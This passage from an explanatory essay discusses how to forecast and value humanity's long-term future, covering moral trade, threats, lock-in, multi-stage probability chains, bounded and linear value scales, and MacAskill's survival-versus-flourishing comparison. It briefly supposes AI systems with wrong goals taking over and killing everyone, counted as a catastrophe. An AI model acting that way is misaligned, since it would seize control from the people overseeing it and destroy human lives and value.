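- The groups must be able to trust each other's promises. Advanced AI might help by making contracts that nobody can break and by finding deals that people would miss.
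- Their wishes must be compatible. One group may want bliss and another wisdom, and they could create beings that have both. But two groups that want all worship to go to different gods have little to trade, even though their values look alike.

The last requirement may be the hardest to meet. A group that always wants more resources, however much it has, won't easily give any up to a rival that wants the same. Forethought roughly guesses that if one in 1,000 people had altruistic aims, they would make up about one in 100 of the people who always want more, which is a larger share but still a small minority.

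A very good future might also come about without anyone aiming at it. Most people in history tried to enrich themselves rather than the world, yet the world became far richer. But people who pursue only their own interests have no reason to create happy lives that don't benefit them, and they may have a reason to create digital servants that are useful but miserable. Self-interest could therefore produce a much better world than today's without achieving most of the good that was possible.

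### Threats, concentrated power and early lock-in

The freedom to bargain also lets people make threats. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, Alice can threaten to mistreat animals unless he gives her some of his resources. Whether or not he agrees, he will probably think the world is worse than if she had never been involved. If suffering counts for more than happiness, or takes fewer resources to produce, carrying out even a small share of such threats could destroy most of the future's value. Forethought doubts that every group would accept a legal system that prevented threats. It also notes that there is little public research on the problem, partly because writing about threats could encourage people to make them.

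Trade works less well if power is concentrated, because a small ruling group is less likely to include anyone with good values. Trade can also fail in a democracy, because a majority could ban something it cares little about even if a minority considers it the most valuable thing in the world.

Decisions may also come too early, before people have had time to reflect. An event "locks in" some feature of the future if it greatly reduces the uncertainty about how that feature will turn out in the long run. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), by MacAskill, describes how a dominant government could use AI to lock in a constitution:

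1. It trains an AI system to understand the constitution and to have its enforcement as a goal.
2. It puts the system in charge of enforcement, or designs all police and military robots to obey the constitution.
3. It stores copies in several places so that nobody can destroy them all.
4. From time to time, it reloads the original to check that later versions still have the same goal.

Rulers in the past died, and their successors often had different goals. Advanced technology could let rulers live indefinitely. It could also let them design citizens who approve of them, so a dictatorship might not need surveillance. A government could also entrench itself gradually. If it is secure for ten years, it might use that time to secure another 20, and then use those to secure 40 more.

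*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a critical forum post, argues that narrowing the range of possible futures need not make the average future worse. People who live forever might entrench their mistakes, but they might also learn from them and become far wiser than anyone today. This is a fair objection to counting every form of permanence as a loss. It is less convincing for dictatorship, because people who seize power are more likely than others to be cruel or narcissistic, and a dictator never has to listen to opposing arguments. Dictatorship also removes the gains from trade between groups with different values.

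### How hopeful do these routes make us?

MacAskill once thought that the average value of the future, if humanity survives, was less than 1% of what it could be. Arguments about convergence and trade moved him close to 10%, and after examining them in more depth he settled on 5–10%, according to *Convergence and Compromise*. This average limits the probability of a very good future. If no future is worse than extinction, an average of 10% allows at most a 20% chance of a future with at least half of the best feasible value, because 20% × 50% = 10%.

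Others see more reason for hope. Carl Shulman, in the comments on the summary by MacAskill and colleagues, describes worlds in which better thinking, better bargaining and greater wealth lead society to get things right systematically. Moorhouse adds that the expected value of the future can be much higher if the factors are more closely correlated, even if none of them improves on average. In the five-factor model, if all five factors always had the same score, the average product would rise from 3% to 17%, and the chance of a mostly-great future from 0.6% to about 13%.

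In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse also describes several positions from which someone could consistently be optimistic. They might want whatever is truly valuable and trust future people to discover it. They might expect society to reflect much as they would. They might be satisfied if their own part of the universe goes well and the rest contains nothing terrible. Or they might want things that other groups can easily provide. He thinks these positions are harder to defend than they first appear, but not hopeless. People who need only their own part of the universe to go well can be optimistic without predicting a better future than MacAskill does, because their standard for a good future is lower.

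### A chain of four conditions

Suppose a forecaster wants to estimate the probability of a mostly-great future for all sentient beings. The chain below has four conditions, and each probability is the chance that a condition holds if all the earlier ones do. "Catastrophe" here means human extinction or a takeover by AI, so that dictatorship isn't counted twice. The inputs are illustrative.

| Condition | Probability | Running total |
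|---|---|---|
| No catastrophe | 0.85 | 85% |
| No lasting seizure of power by a person or group | 0.8 | 68% |
| Society protects non-human minds | 0.4 | 27% |
| Society uses its resources well | 0.3 | 8% |

The forecaster thinks each of the first two conditions will probably hold, yet gives a mostly-great future only about an 8% chance. Giving the last condition a probability of 0.1 would lower that to under 3%, while 0.6 would raise it to 16%. That condition, "uses its resources well", covers population, space and much else, so forecasters have the least evidence about it.

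The chain makes it easier to see where people disagree. Two forecasters who give overall chances of 8% and 16% can compare their figures for each condition and may find that they differ only about non-human minds, where one gives 0.4 and the other 0.8. But a chain can make a poor estimate look rigorous.

### Do long chains give answers that are too low?

In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. He listed six stages and gave Trump at best a 50% chance of passing each, and 0.5⁶ is about 1.6%. By late March, Trump had passed four of them. Two more stages at 50% would have left him with a 25% chance, but prediction markets gave him 75%. *Multiple stage fallacy*, which uses this example, says a low forecast may have been reasonable in 2015. Silver's more likely mistake was thinking that a candidate who had passed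 four stages would still have only even odds at each of the last two.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about risks from AI, rejects the method. He argues that people don't adjust the chances of later stages enough when they assume the earlier ones went well, and that they overlook other ways to reach the same result. He also argues that people favor moderate probabilities, so listing more stages lowers their answer. If ten stages each have a 95% chance, the chance of all ten is about 60%, but a cautious forecaster who gives each stage 80% will arrive at about 11%.

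One of his examples of the fallacy was a blogger's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) will work. The blogger, jefftk (2016), replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* that he had estimated each stage assuming the earlier ones had succeeded, and that he saw no other serious route to success. He agreed that people find it hard to imagine the earlier stages vividly enough, but defended the method because it makes them think through the steps. He added that businesses estimate how many potential customers will buy something by breaking the process into stages, and that this works better than a single guess. But businesses can measure what happens at each stage, which nobody can do for the future of civilisation.

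The same objection applies to the four-condition chain. A society that has protected non-human minds has probably listened to moral arguments that went against its own interests, so we should be more confident that it will also use its resources well. A forecaster who chose 0.3 based on today's politics probably chose too low a number.

### Adding a second route

The forecaster can deal with the objection by including convergence as a separate route. Suppose that, if the first two conditions hold, there is a 0.25 chance of wide moral convergence, and that this would make the last two conditions hold together with a probability of 0.9. Without convergence, the old figures of 0.4 and 0.3 apply. The chance of a mostly-great future is then

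0.85 × 0.8 × (0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.4 × 0.3) = 0.68 × 0.315 ≈ 21%

These new inputs are illustrative too. The total is more than two and a half times the original 8%, partly because the last two conditions are now correlated and partly because convergence makes each more likely by itself. If neither condition holds when convergence fails to deliver both, and the two are independent in worlds without convergence, the overall chance that society protects non-human minds rises from 40% to 52.5%, and the chance that it uses its resources well rises from 30% to 45%. With these higher chances but no correlation, the total would be 0.68 × 0.525 × 0.45 ≈ 16%. The other five percentage points come from the correlation.

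The original 0.4 and 0.3 might already include the possibility of convergence. If so, the forecaster should first lower them to describe only worlds without convergence, or the calculation will count that possibility twice.

The total also depends strongly on the chance of convergence, rising from about 11% if that chance is 5% to about 35% if it is 50%. The arguments in *Convergence and Compromise* support a low chance. A total of 21% is more hopeful than MacAskill's estimates allow, because it implies a 25% chance of a very good future if catastrophe is avoided, and his average value of 10% permits at most 20%.

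Adding more routes can cause the opposite error. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*, a forum post by TFD, points out that if someone slightly overestimates the chance of each of many routes and adds up the estimates, the total will be far too high. With ten routes, overestimating each by three percentage points adds 30 points to the total.

Routes can also overlap. Suppose the forecaster adds moral trade, gives it a 20% chance and thinks it would deliver the last two conditions half the time. If trade happens only in worlds without wide convergence, the total rises from 21% to about 27%:

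0.68 × (0.25 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.55 × 0.4 × 0.3) ≈ 27%

But if trade happens only in worlds where people have already converged on good values, it adds little or nothing, because the calculation already includes most of the success in those worlds.

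## How can different futures be given comparable values?

If a forecaster gives a mostly-great future a 21% chance, the other 79% could consist of pleasant, empty or terrible futures. To estimate how good the future will be on average, the forecaster has to assign a number to each kind of future. This requires a value scale with a zero, a unit and a rule for futures worse than zero.

### Choosing a zero and a unit

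The values of futures, like temperatures in Celsius or Fahrenheit, are measured on a scale with an arbitrary zero and an arbitrary unit. A day at 20°C isn't twice as hot as a day at 10°C, since the same two days are 68°F and 50°F. But both scales agree on which day is hotter and on which of two temperature changes is larger. Similarly, we can multiply the value of every future by the same positive number, or add the same amount to every value, without changing which futures or gambles are better. But a claim that one future is 10% as good as another depends on where we put the zero.

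Moorhouse and MacAskill assign 0% to human extinction with no morally valuable successor and 100% to the best feasible future. Suppose the worst feasible future is as bad as the best is good, so that it scores −100%. If we instead assigned 0% to that worst future and kept the best at 100%, extinction would score 50%, and a future that used to score 10% would score 55%. The higher score would make that future sound far better without giving anyone a new reason to act differently.

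A person can place other futures on the scale by comparing gambles:

value of a future = p, if that future for certain is exactly as good as a gamble with a chance p of the best feasible future and a chance 1 − p of extinction

Suppose Ana compares common-sense utopia with gambles of this kind. She would hope for the utopia if the gamble offered a 60% chance of the best feasible future, and for the gamble if it offered 95%. At 80% the two seem equally good to her, so she values common-sense utopia at 80%. She is judging only what to hope for, and may still think it wrong for anybody to take such a gamble with other people's lives.

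The method works only if she can compare every pair of prospects and her comparisons are consistent. Some reasonable moral views don't allow this. For example, someone might think that a deeply religious civilisation and a brilliant scientific one are good in such different ways that neither is better, but they aren't equal.

Few futures would score exactly zero. From many moral perspectives, even a world where AI with the wrong goals had taken over would probably have some value or disvalue. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) therefore counts a future as near-zero if it scores within 0.1 percentage points of zero, and defines an existential catastrophe as anything that essentially guarantees such a future.

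The scores can also change when we learn about the rest of the universe, because Forethought measures value as the difference that life from Earth makes. Suppose the future is on course to be worth 10 out of a possible 100, but aliens would create value worth 5 in the same region of space if humanity died out. Humanity's contribution is then 5 out of a possible 95, and the score falls from 10% to about 5%. An AI that killed everyone and filled that space with worthless structures would score below zero, because it would keep the aliens out. When comparing futures with this kind of takeover, Forethought suggests setting zero instead at the value of a future in which non-sentient AIs spread through space to pursue a worthless goal, such as making paperclips.

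### The same average from very different prospects

Suppose there is a 10% chance of a near-best future that scores 100%, and humanity otherwise goes extinct. The expected value is 0.1 × 100% = 10%. A guaranteed future that scores 10% has the same expected value, but with no risk of extinction and no chance of a near-best outcome. MacAskill's estimate that the future will achieve 5–10% of the best feasible value if humanity survives is also an expected value. It doesn't mean he gives a near-best future a 5–10% chance.

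Anyone who prefers the guaranteed future to the gamble is really disputing its score of 10%, because the scale itself comes from comparing gambles.

An average also gives no special importance to thresholds. Raising a future's score from 45% to 55% makes it mostly-great, but as Moorhouse and MacAskill point out, this adds no more value than raising it from 10% to 20%.

### One forecast on three scales

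AI Impacts' five-way question asks only for probabilities, so anyone who wants an average has to choose the values. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) coded the answers from 2 for "extremely good" to −2 for "extremely bad". They multiplied each person's probabilities by these values and added the results. The expected value was 0.59 in their 2019 survey, roughly midway between "neutral" and "on balance good". The 2016 value was 0.52, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08).

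On this coding, an extremely good outcome is twice as good as an "on balance good" one, and human extinction is exactly as bad as rapid growth in flourishing is good. Respondents gave only probabilities, so we don't know whether they would have agreed with these values.

The table applies three scales to one invented forecast. The steep scale uses Moorhouse and MacAskill's zero and unit, so 0.5 means half the value of the best feasible future. The last column changes only the value of the worst category.

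| Outcome | Probability | Survey coding | Steep scale | Steep scale, negative worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 20% | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| On balance good | 30% | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Neutral | 25% | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| On balance bad | 15% | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Extremely bad | 10% | −2 | 0 | −1 |
| **Expected value** | | **0.35** | **0.1175** | **0.0175** |

On the steep scale, the top category contributes 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, which is 85% of the total. If the worst value is −1, the bottom category subtracts 0.1 and cancels that contribution. If the worst value were below −1.175, the future's expected value would be negative, even though the forecaster gives good outcomes a 50% chance and bad ones only 25%.

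The survey coding and the steep scale use different units, so a result three times as high on the survey coding doesn't mean the future looks three times as good. But we can compare what each scale implies about priorities. On the survey coding, moving one percentage point of probability from "extremely bad" to "neutral" adds 0.02 to the expected value, and so does moving one from "neutral" to "extremely good". On the steep scale, the shift from "neutral" to "extremely good" adds 49 times as much as the shift from "extremely bad" to "neutral". With the negative worst case, the shift away from "extremely bad" adds about twice as much as the shift to "extremely good".

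The choice of scale can also reverse a decision. Suppose a cautious policy would change the five probabilities to 5%, 65%, 25%, 5% and 0%. On the survey coding, the policy would raise the expected value from 0.35 to 0.70. On the steep scale, it would lower the expected value from 0.1175 to 0.06, because it gives up most of the chance of an extremely good outcome. If the worst case on the steep scale is given a negative value, the policy would instead raise the expected value from 0.0175 to 0.06.

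The "extremely bad" category is too broad for any of these scales because it covers both extinction, which scores zero on Moorhouse and MacAskill's scale, and worlds full of suffering, which could score far lower. If the forecaster's 10% consists of 9% for extinction and 1% for a world that scores −1, the expected value on the steep scale is 0.1075. That is much closer to the 0.1175 it would be if the full 10% were for extinction than to the 0.0175 it would be if the full 10% were for the world that scores −1.

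### How much is a rich but small civilisation worth?

If value rises linearly with resources, two galaxies full of good lives are twice as good as one. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that we could affect 20 billion galaxies, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the best feasible value. Forethought's near-zero range extends up to 0.1% of that value, which on a linear view equals 20 million ideal galaxies. An ideal society throughout the Milky Way would therefore count as an existential catastrophe if it permanently ruled out expanding to other galaxies.

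If value has an upper bound, each addition matters less than the one before, and the total never passes a limit. For illustration, let s be the number of star systems that each hold a common-sense utopia, and let

value = s ÷ (s + 1)

The table compares this invented formula with a linear scale, assuming that every civilisation uses its resources equally well.

| Size of the civilisation | Linear value | Bounded value |
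|---|---|---|
| One star system | 10⁻²² | 0.5 |
| Nine star systems | 9 × 10⁻²² | 0.9 |
| The Milky Way | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ | Almost 1 |
| All 10²² stars within reach | 1 | Almost 1 |

A rich civilisation around one star is worth next to nothing on the linear scale, but half the maximum on the bounded one. Suppose we had to choose between that civilisation for certain and a gamble with a 0.001% chance of the best feasible future and a 99.999% chance of extinction. The gamble is worth about 10¹⁷ times as much as the certain civilisation on the linear scale, while the civilisation is worth about 50,000 times as much as the gamble on the bounded scale. Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge that linear views can seem fanatical in cases like this, which is one reason to consider an upper bound.

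On a linear view, a civilisation could fill the universe with moderately good things and still fall short of a high score, because the best experiences may be far better than ordinary ones. Bertrand Russell wrote, probably with some exaggeration, that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy that love brought him. In one preliminary survey, over half of respondents said that their most intense experience had been at least twice as intense as their second most intense. If future minds can have much better experiences than ours, a high score on a linear view requires nearly all resources to go to the best uses. If value has an upper bound, a civilisation's large size can make up for poor use of its resources.

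An upper limit on value gives common-sense utopia a high score only if it applies to the difference that humanity makes, and is low enough for one rich civilisation to come close to it. Moorhouse and MacAskill think it is most natural to limit the value of the whole universe, which may be infinite and probably contains a vast number of alien civilisations. Humanity can change that total only slightly, and a curve is almost straight over such a short stretch, so value would still be linear for our purposes.

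### Adding up good and bad

A bounded scale also needs a rule for futures that contain both happiness and suffering. We can bound the good and the bad separately and then subtract, or subtract first and bound the result. Using the same formula for good and bad, we can compare a future with 10 units of good and 1 of bad to one with 5 units of good and nothing bad.

| Method | 10 good, 1 bad | 5 good, 0 bad |
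|---|---|---|
| Bound each, then subtract | 10/11 − 1/2 = 0.41 | 5/6 = 0.83 |
| Subtract, then bound | 9/10 = 0.90 | 5/6 = 0.83 |

Both methods give strange results at large scales. A civilisation might fill all 10²² stars, with wonderful lives everywhere except around one star, where people suffer as much as people in a utopia flourish. If we bound the good and the bad separately, the good is worth almost 1 and the bad −0.5, so this civilisation scores slightly less than a single star system with a common-sense utopia. If we instead subtract the bad from the good before bounding, a future with millions of galaxies of misery and just enough happiness elsewhere to balance it scores zero, and adding one utopian star system raises the score to 0.5.

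Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude from cases like these that most plausible moral views are "fussy", meaning only a narrow range of futures would be mostly-great. They think views with a low limit on humanity's contribution, where we subtract before applying the limit, are probably more easygoing, but they find those views implausible.

The argument against bounded views is weaker than it looks, because it relies partly on their strange results, and linear views have strange results too. A linear view can require giving up a guaranteed paradise for a 0.001% chance of something better. Someone who can't accept that may prefer a bounded view despite its oddities, and for that person, common-sense utopia can still score 80% or more.

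### Population size and suffering

Population ethics can change which future is at the top of the scale. If the only possible futures besides extinction were the two from the earlier example, 10 billion people with a well-being of 100 each and 1 trillion people with a well-being of 5 each, the large population would score 100% on the total view and the small one 20%. With a critical level of 10, the small population would score 100% and the large one about −556%, more than five times as far below extinction as the best future is above it. Two forecasters who held these views could agree on every probability and still disagree about whether the future was worth having.

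Views about suffering can have an even larger effect. In one online discussion, a commenter claimed that utilitarians wouldn't worry much about 10³⁰ suffering people in a universe with 10⁴⁰ flourishing ones. A utilitarian replied that it would be extremely awful. If one suffering life cancels one flourishing life, the suffering lowers the total by only one part in 10 billion. To cancel all the good, each suffering life would have to count 10 billion times as much as a flourishing one. Others hold that no amount of happiness can make up for extreme suffering, so no fixed ratio can compare the two.

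A lower limit on value would keep terrible futures from dominating the calculation, but Moorhouse and MacAskill find such a limit implausible. Near the limit, a vast amount of extra suffering would hardly lower a future's value, so a little extra happiness could seem to justify that suffering.

If the value scale has no lower limit, small risks of terrible futures can outweigh everything else. Suppose the best feasible future is worth 1 and the worst is worth −10,000. A 1 in 10,000 chance of the worst would cancel out a near certainty of the best. Someone using this scale might regard extinction as better than a future that will very probably be wonderful. A forecaster using such a scale needs careful estimates of very small probabilities, which people find hardest to give.

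### Does the chance of utopia matter more than p(doom)?

An argument from an online forum shows what a linear scale can do to an estimate. It compares three outcomes:

- Humanity goes extinct.
- A superintelligent AI with ordinary human values helps people settle every reachable galaxy, with 10 billion happy humans for each star. The argument treats this as a mediocre outcome.
- A utilitarian AI uses every joule of energy to produce positive experiences. The author calculates that this utopia would contain at least 10¹⁵ times as much well-being as the mediocre outcome.

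With that ratio, a one-in-a-billion chance of the utopia is worth a million times as much as the certainty of the mediocre outcome. Preventing extinction is valuable almost entirely because it keeps the utopia possible. Suppose there is a 50% chance that people keep control of AI and, if they do, a 1% chance that they give it utilitarian values. The chance of the utopia is then 0.5%. Eliminating the risk of losing control would double that chance, and so would raising the chance of utilitarian values from 1% to 2%. The author therefore suggested that people might be underrating work on AI's values compared with work to reduce p(doom).

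One reader asked what would follow if the chance of the utopia were below 10⁻²⁵. The utopia would then add less than a ten-billionth of the value of one mediocre future, and the argument would fail. The ratio is also doubtful. Another reader pointed out that 10 billion people is fewer than Earth alone may soon support without superintelligent AI. If an AI with ordinary human values could support a billion times as many people, the ratio would drop from 10¹⁵ to about a million.

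Other readers denied that the third outcome was a utopia. Some said it lacked love, friendship and meaningful challenges, and one thought that turning galaxies, plants, hills and dogs into simulated brains would be a nightmare. They object to how the outcomes are valued, so better estimates of energy or population wouldn't resolve their objection. Someone who thinks value has an upper limit could accept all the author's numbers and still think that happy people throughout every galaxy had achieved nearly everything worth achieving.

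Another objection was that utilitarians are defecting in a prisoner's dilemma if they leave the prevention of extinction to others and work on giving AI their own values. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by not cooperating, but everyone loses if nobody cooperates. Religious and political groups could reason the same way about their own ideals, and humanity might die out while they competed. The critic suggested that people could cooperate on ordinary human values, which already include concern for happiness. One defender of the argument replied that utilitarians should cooperate, but should decide how to do so with their own values in mind.

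An objection about compromise changed the author's mind. A powerful AI might use about half of the universe to produce happiness, most of the other half for some other goal that always benefits from more resources, and a few planets for people who want an ordinary human life. By the utilitarian standard, this is about half as good as the full utopia, but it may be much more likely because AI developers face pressure to accommodate many values. For example, if the compromise has a 10% chance and the full utopia has a 1% chance, the compromise adds 5% of the utopia's value to the average, while the full utopia adds 1%.

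The author accepted that the original framework was wrong and that partly utilitarian AI has the higher expected value. The revised argument was about how much influence utilitarian values would have on AI. Even this is hard to measure, because a group's results may not match its influence. If everyone else's wishes were easy to satisfy, utilitarians with 5% of the votes might get more than half of what they wanted. But another commenter doubted such compromises were likely, and the person who raised the objection became less sure of it.

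The concession removes much of the conflict between groups, because utilitarians can now gain more from sharing influence than from trying to win all of it. Whether the chance of utopia matters less than p(doom) still depends on whether value is linear.

### Acting without knowing which scale is right

Someone unsure which moral view is correct can rate each option on every view, weight each rating by how likely that view is to be true, and add up the results. The total is the option's expected choiceworthiness. Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate this with three utilitarian views, each with a one-third chance of being right.

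| Future | Unbounded | Bounded above and below | Bounded above only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

The average value of common-sense utopia across the three views is (0.0001 + 0.8 + 0.8) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.53, so it is as good as a 53% chance of the best feasible future with extinction otherwise. But this calculation assumes that the difference in value between extinction and the best feasible future is the same on all three views. The views themselves give no basis for this assumption, so averaging their values is like adding up dollars, yen and pounds without knowing the exchange rates.

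The assumption can determine which option ranks higher. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a safety-focused option with an upside-focused one. The safety-focused option has a 5% chance of the best future, a 90% chance of common-sense utopia and a 5% chance of extinction. The upside-focused option has a 70% chance of the best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia, which we can value as the worst feasible future.

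Another way to set the exchange rates is to compare the views in pairs. The unbounded view and the view that is bounded only above treat suffering the same way, so they plausibly agree on how bad the worst future is. That future scores −1 on the unbounded view and −10,000 on the other, so we should multiply all the unbounded view's scores by 10,000. The two bounded views plausibly agree on how good the best future is, so their scores stay as they are.

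| Option | Average if all views agree on the best future | Average with exchange rates from pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-focused | 0.53 | 167 |
| Upside-focused | −333 | 1,667 |

With the original scores, the upside-focused option is far worse than extinction because of the −10,000 score. With the new exchange rates, it is ten times as good as the safety-focused option. Another method rescales the views so that each has the same spread of values across possible outcomes, and none has higher stakes overall. The safety-focused option is then slightly better than the upside-focused one.

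Moorhouse and MacAskill argue against tying the exchange rate to the best or worst feasible future, because those depend on the size of the universe. Around the 1920s, cosmologists began to realise that the part of the universe we could affect was over a billion times larger than people had thought. If the value of the best future were fixed at 1, that discovery would have cut the unbounded view's influence over choices of a familiar size to less than a billionth of its previous level, which seems absurd. They think the more plausible methods give the unbounded view more influence when all the options are better than extinction, but they avoid strong conclusions. Their caution is justified because no observation could tell us the correct exchange rate.

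We can avoid exchange rates by imagining a moral parliament, in which each moral view has delegates in proportion to how likely it is to be true. The delegates debate, bargain and vote. In the example, delegates for both bounded views would choose the safety-focused option, which scores 0.77 for them, and outvote the unbounded view's delegates by two to one. But the unbounded view's delegates might offer their support on other questions in return for the use of distant galaxies, which the other delegates hardly care about.

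A parliament's decision depends on its rules for bargaining and voting, and a simple majority could ignore a minority for whom far more is at stake. A parliament also chooses between options without scoring each future, so it can help someone decide what to do but can't supply the values a forecaster needs to calculate an average.

### Probabilities before weights

A forecaster should publish the probability of each outcome before assigning values to the outcomes. Readers can then apply their own values, which they can't do if they see only the expected value. An expected value of 0.1175 on the steep scale could come from the forecast in the table, or from a 23.5% chance of an extremely good outcome and a 76.5% chance of extinction.

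Asking forecasters for probabilities before values may also help them keep the two separate. Someone who has just judged a future to be horrifying might overstate its chance. The list of outcomes should separate extinction from futures worse than extinction, and should describe each outcome by what happens in it. If one category is simply "a very good future", the probability a forecaster gives it will depend on which futures they consider very good.

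The values can follow in a separate table that shows what scores zero, what scores 100% and how low the worst future scores. The forecaster should calculate the expected value on at least two scales, such as a linear one and a bounded one. If the same policy scores highest on both, people can support it without settling the moral question. If different policies score highest, the forecaster should report both results, because averaging them would require another arbitrary exchange rate.

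## How does the chance of flourishing compare with the risk of catastrophe?

MacAskill thinks humanity has more to gain from making the future better than from making survival more likely. He supposes that we have an 80% chance of surviving and that, if we do, the future will on average achieve 10% of the best feasible value. On these numbers, the loss from not flourishing is 36 times the loss from not surviving. The ratio depends on how we count a loss that both problems cause together, and it doesn't account for how hard each problem is to reduce.

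### Survival times flourishing

In MacAskill's model, S is the probability that nothing this century locks in a future of near-zero value. F is the average value of the future if we survive, as a share of the best feasible future's value, so it isn't the probability of flourishing.

expected value = S × F + (1 − S) × (value if we don't survive)

If we don't survive, the value is close to zero by definition, so the last term disappears and the expected value is roughly S × F. With S = 0.8 and F = 0.1, it is 0.08, or 8% of the best feasible value.

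This leaves out later centuries. A catastrophe in 2300 would also destroy most of the future's value, so Forethought's full derivation includes the chance of surviving after 2100. It assumes that nobody can affect that chance today, so including it changes the value of every option by the same factor and doesn't change which is best. In the Forethought discussion of the series, a reader objected that we need safety that lasts beyond one century. MacAskill replied that later risks reduce the value of surviving this century and of improving the future in the same proportion.

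### The loss that both problems share

To measure each problem, MacAskill asks how much we would gain by solving it completely.

| Change | S | F | Expected value | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 | – |
| Survival becomes certain | 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| The future is the best feasible if we survive | 0.8 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.92 |

The ratio of 36 is the gain from solving only the flourishing problem (0.72) divided by the gain from solving only the survival problem (0.02). These gains add up to 0.74, but solving both problems would gain 0.92. The other 0.18, which we gain only by solving both, is (1 − S) × (1 − F) = 0.2 × 0.9. It is the extra value that an excellent future would have in the worlds where we currently don't survive.

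If we assign this joint loss entirely to non-survival, the loss from non-survival becomes 0.20 and the ratio falls to 0.72 ÷ 0.20 = 3.6. If we assign it entirely to non-flourishing, the ratio rises to 0.90 ÷ 0.02 = 45. An equal split gives 0.81 ÷ 0.11, or about 7.

MacAskill's figure of 36 is correct for someone who could solve one problem completely while the other stayed as it was. But saying that non-flourishing causes 36 times as much of the total loss as non-survival would be misleading, because the ratio leaves out the joint loss of 0.18, which is nine times the 0.02 he counts for non-survival. Someone who expects others to make the future excellent should value ensuring survival at 0.20, because every future they save would then be excellent.

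### What can action achieve?

Nobody can solve either problem completely, so comparing small improvements is more useful. Raising S by one percentage point adds 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 to the expected value, while raising F by one point adds 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008, eight times as much. The joint loss hardly matters for such small steps. Raising F from 10% to 12.5% would add as much value as removing the entire 20% risk of catastrophe.

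The ratio goes back to 36 if we compare equal percentage cuts in the two problems, because removing 1% of the shortfall in survival raises S by 0.2 points, while removing 1% of the shortfall in flourishing raises F by 0.9 points. Neither comparison shows what the same amount of money or work would achieve. If a budget could raise either S by 0.1 points or F by 0.01 points, spending it on survival would add 0.0001 and spending it on flourishing would add 0.00008. Survival would then be the better investment, even though each point of F is worth more.

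Forethought guesses that work on flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected than work on survival, and 10 to 100 times less tractable (harder to make progress on). Part of the argument that flourishing is more neglected is that people badly want to stay alive. The US government values a typical life at about $10 million in safety spending decisions. By that standard, Americans should together be willing to pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1% risk of a catastrophe that would kill them all. There is no similar demand for, say, making the best use of distant galaxies.

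But people who want to survive don't always act accordingly. Readers in the Forethought discussion pointed out that an AI company may take risks because it expects its rivals to take them anyway, and that people spend little on ageing research although ageing kills most of them. Survival may therefore be more neglected than people's fear of death suggests.

Forethought thinks the neglect of work on flourishing roughly offsets its low tractability, and puts the difference in scale at about 100 to 1. Taken literally, these estimates make work on flourishing about 100 times as valuable as work on preventing catastrophe. Yet Forethought claims only that it is "at least in the same ballpark of priority", and MacAskill says he isn't confident that it is better because of concerns about tractability. That caution makes sense because few people have tried such work and there is little evidence about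 what it achieves.

Researchers can start by studying which values to give today's AI systems, or how to prevent military coups that use AI. Rules for mining asteroids could set precedents for dividing up the rest of space. But AI safety took many years to develop as a field, and new fields may not have that long. Forethought considers work in the most neglected areas more promising if artificial general intelligence (AGI) is at least three years away.

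### What if catastrophe is more likely?

Several readers thought MacAskill was too optimistic about survival. One argued that people who spend the most time on aligning AI with human goals tend to become more pessimistic. Another replied that people who are already worried are more likely to enter the field.

The comparison doesn't require a low risk. If we solve one problem and leave the other as it is, the ratio of the gains is

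S × (1 − F) ÷ (F × (1 − S))

This is above 1 whenever S is larger than F. So if F is 0.1, non-flourishing is the larger problem as long as the risk of catastrophe is below 90%. But the result is less secure if we assign the joint loss to non-survival, as the third and fourth rows of the table show.

| S | F | Ratio if each is solved alone | Ratio with joint loss assigned to non-survival | Value of a point of F in points of S |
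|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 361 | 18 | 19 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 36 | 3.6 | 8 |
| 0.65 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 9 | 0.9 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |

The estimate of F also has a large effect. Forethought treats 0.65 and 0.5 as the least favourable pair in its reasonable range, and at those values the advantage of flourishing nearly disappears. The arguments about moral convergence and trade that support a low F therefore matter as much to the comparison as the arguments about p(doom).

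### Worlds that only just survive

Multiplying an overall S by an overall F can hide a link between them. Forethought illustrates this with a world that is equally likely to be well run or badly run. If it is well run, the risk of catastrophe is 2%, and a surviving world's future is worth 19% of the best feasible value. If it is badly run, the risk is 38%, and a surviving world's future is worth 1%. The risk averages 20% and the value averages 10%, as in MacAskill's example.

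Suppose we learn that our work has prevented a catastrophe. Catastrophes are 19 times as likely in the badly run world, so there is now a 95% chance that we live in that one. The expected value of the future we saved is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 19% = 1.9%, about a fifth of the 10% we might have assumed.

If we use these numbers in the calculation for the whole problem, preventing every catastrophe would add only 0.2 × 1.9% = 0.0038, compared with 0.02 before. Making every surviving world the best feasible would add about 0.70. The ratio rises from 36 to about 185, although it is still only 3.5 if we assign the joint loss to non-survival. Worlds saved from catastrophe are worth little in this example because they are badly run, so someone who also expects to fix that has much more reason to save them.

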